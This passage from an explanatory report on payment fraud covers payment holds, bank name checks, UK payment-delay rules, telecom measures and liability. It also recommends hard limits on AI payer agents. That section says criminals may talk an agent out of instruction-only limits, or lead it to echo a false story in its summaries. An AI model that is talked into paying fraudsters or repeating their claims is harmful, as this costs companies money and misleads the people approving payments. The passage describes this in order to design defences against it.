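With these costs, a hold is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud exceeds 0.2%. Even before the callback, the average change in the earlier example has a 0.1% chance of being a fraud that gets past the other checks, so the company doesn't need to hold a routine change once the callback is complete.

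Waiting alone achieves little. In Deloitte's teaching case, a six-day hold would have expired a month before the supplier complained. If the daily chance of discovery is 2% instead of 25%, even the first day of waiting costs more than it saves. The company should use the delay to tell the supplier that somebody has asked to change the account, for instance by sending a letter or text message to its old contact details. A notice sent only by email may reach the criminal.

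AFP also advises companies to set clear policies on standard turnaround times for payments. Suppliers who know the policy will expect a few days' delay, so a demand for immediate payment will stand out.

### Limits for payer agents

The Washington auditors wrote their rules for employees, but most of the rules also fit payer agents. The auditors say that staff who process invoices should not be able to edit supplier records or create payment files. An agent that reads invoices should have the same restrictions, because any outsider can send it text.

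**Spending caps.** The bank or payment system should enforce a limit per payment and per day, because a criminal may be able to talk an agent out of a limit that exists only in its instructions. The daily limit is needed because the agent could split a large sum into smaller payments. The auditors suggest considering how much insurance would cover when setting limits with the bank. For example, a hypothetical company that pays up to $150,000 on a busy day and has $250,000 of cover could set a daily cap of $200,000, which allows normal work and keeps one day's loss within the insurance. Somebody also has to check the account every day, because the same cap would allow a loss of $4 million over 20 working days without checks.

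**Approved payees.** The agent should pay only accounts on a list that it cannot edit, and a fixed program outside the model should check each payee against the list, as in Uchibeke's test. Nacha recommends templates for regular ACH payments, and these could serve the same purpose if the agent can fill in only the amount.

A person should make the callback before any new account is added to the approved list. Until then, the agent can open the case, find the old contract and withhold payment. If the company wants a second automated check, it should use a system with different information, such as a bank service that confirms who owns an account. Another copy of the same model might accept the same false explanation. A small test payment is weak evidence because it shows only that the account works, and a thief can confirm the amount.

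The person who approves a new account should see the original request and the callback record, because an agent's summary could repeat the criminal's story. Fideuram's two officials similarly relied on messages from the same thieves.

These limits don't rely on the agent's judgement, so they would also contain the damage if criminals found a weakness in a widely used agent. They take away little of the benefit of automation, because the agent can still handle routine invoices to known accounts on its own and the company in the earlier example already pays $6,000 a year for callbacks.

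### What only banks, telephone companies and governments can do

The payer can find out whether the supplier asked for a change of bank details, but it cannot see who opened the receiving account or what other victims have sent there. Wells Fargo's *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape* says that BEC can make it "nearly impossible" for a bank to detect an unauthorised payment. Wells Fargo has an interest in leaving detection to its customers, but the sending bank does have little evidence of fraud when an ordinary payment goes to a plausible new account.

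**Sharing flagged accounts.** The Oregon case showed how a list of accounts reported by earlier victims could protect later ones. The main danger is that innocent people on a shared list could lose access to banking everywhere. The owner of the Oregon account was a fraud victim too. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) encourages British firms to exchange information about delayed payments, within data protection law. Some firms had told the regulator that they had no legal framework or common system for doing this when a customer submits a payment. Limiting the list to accounts that a bank has already frozen, and offering a quick appeal, would avoid much of the harm, but it would not stop a ring that uses each account once.

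**Name checks.** In Britain, checks that the payee's name matches the account holder's now cover more than 99% of Faster Payments transactions, according to FF News. Even without a national system, a mismatch can expose a fraud. The Baltimore Banner reports that a receiving bank flagged a payment from Baltimore because the intended company's name did not match the account holder's. The impostor had submitted all the documents that the city required. Companies that trade under several names would cause many false mismatches, but banks could avoid reviewing most of them by hand if the payer saw the result before the payment left. Criminals can still register a company with a similar name, so a match should not replace the callback.

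British banks may now hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. The FCA says that the suspicion needs an objective factual basis, and that being unusual does not by itself make a payment suspicious. This protects honest customers, but a well-timed false invoice may never meet that test. Banks must cover interest and late charges from the delay, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. Payment start-ups worry that big banks will use the power against them. An adviser quoted in Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* replied that sending money to such a firm is not by itself grounds for suspicion. Longer compulsory holds on every payment would catch more fraud, but the calculation above suggests that they would cost more than they save.

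**Telephone networks.** Phone companies can make it harder to fake a caller's number or move a number to a new SIM card. Since 2021 large American carriers have had to attach digital signatures to many calls so that the receiving carrier can check the number. A signature doesn't identify the speaker, and it doesn't cover WhatsApp, which the criminals used against Fideuram. A waiting period before a number moves to a new SIM would protect callbacks, but it would leave people who have lost their phones without service. SIM swaps are rare enough that a delay for every customer is hard to justify, but businesses could request one for the numbers they use to confirm payments.

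**Liability.** Making banks refund victims gives them a reason to use the other controls. After Britain split the cost between sending and receiving firms, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, according to Frontier Economics. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. The measured saving of £73 million a year exceeded the firms' extra costs by £17 million to £29 million. Frontier then added an estimated £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million in case the rule had caused the whole rise in international scams. The result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

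Refunds could also make payers careless. The PSR has seen no sign that people became significantly less cautious by March 2026, but this is weak evidence because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule. Finance departments would certainly know about a rule that covered them, and some would stop spending $15 on a call if a bank had to refund a $123,000 mistake. Small payment firms would also struggle to pay the refunds. At one British firm, reimbursement costs rose by 2.6% of revenue even with a limit of £85,000 per claim.

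UK Finance argues that technology and telephone companies should take more responsibility, because most scams start online or through telecoms. This argument is stronger for investment scams that start with an online advertisement than for BEC, where the criminal often writes from the supplier's own mailbox.

For company payments, governments would do better to divide liability according to what each party can check. A payer that never rang the supplier to check should bear its own loss. A receiving bank should pay if it let money leave an account after another bank or the police had warned it about that account. Banks would object that this would force them to freeze accounts on weak evidence, so the rule would need to define what counts as a warning and how quickly innocent account holders could get their money released.
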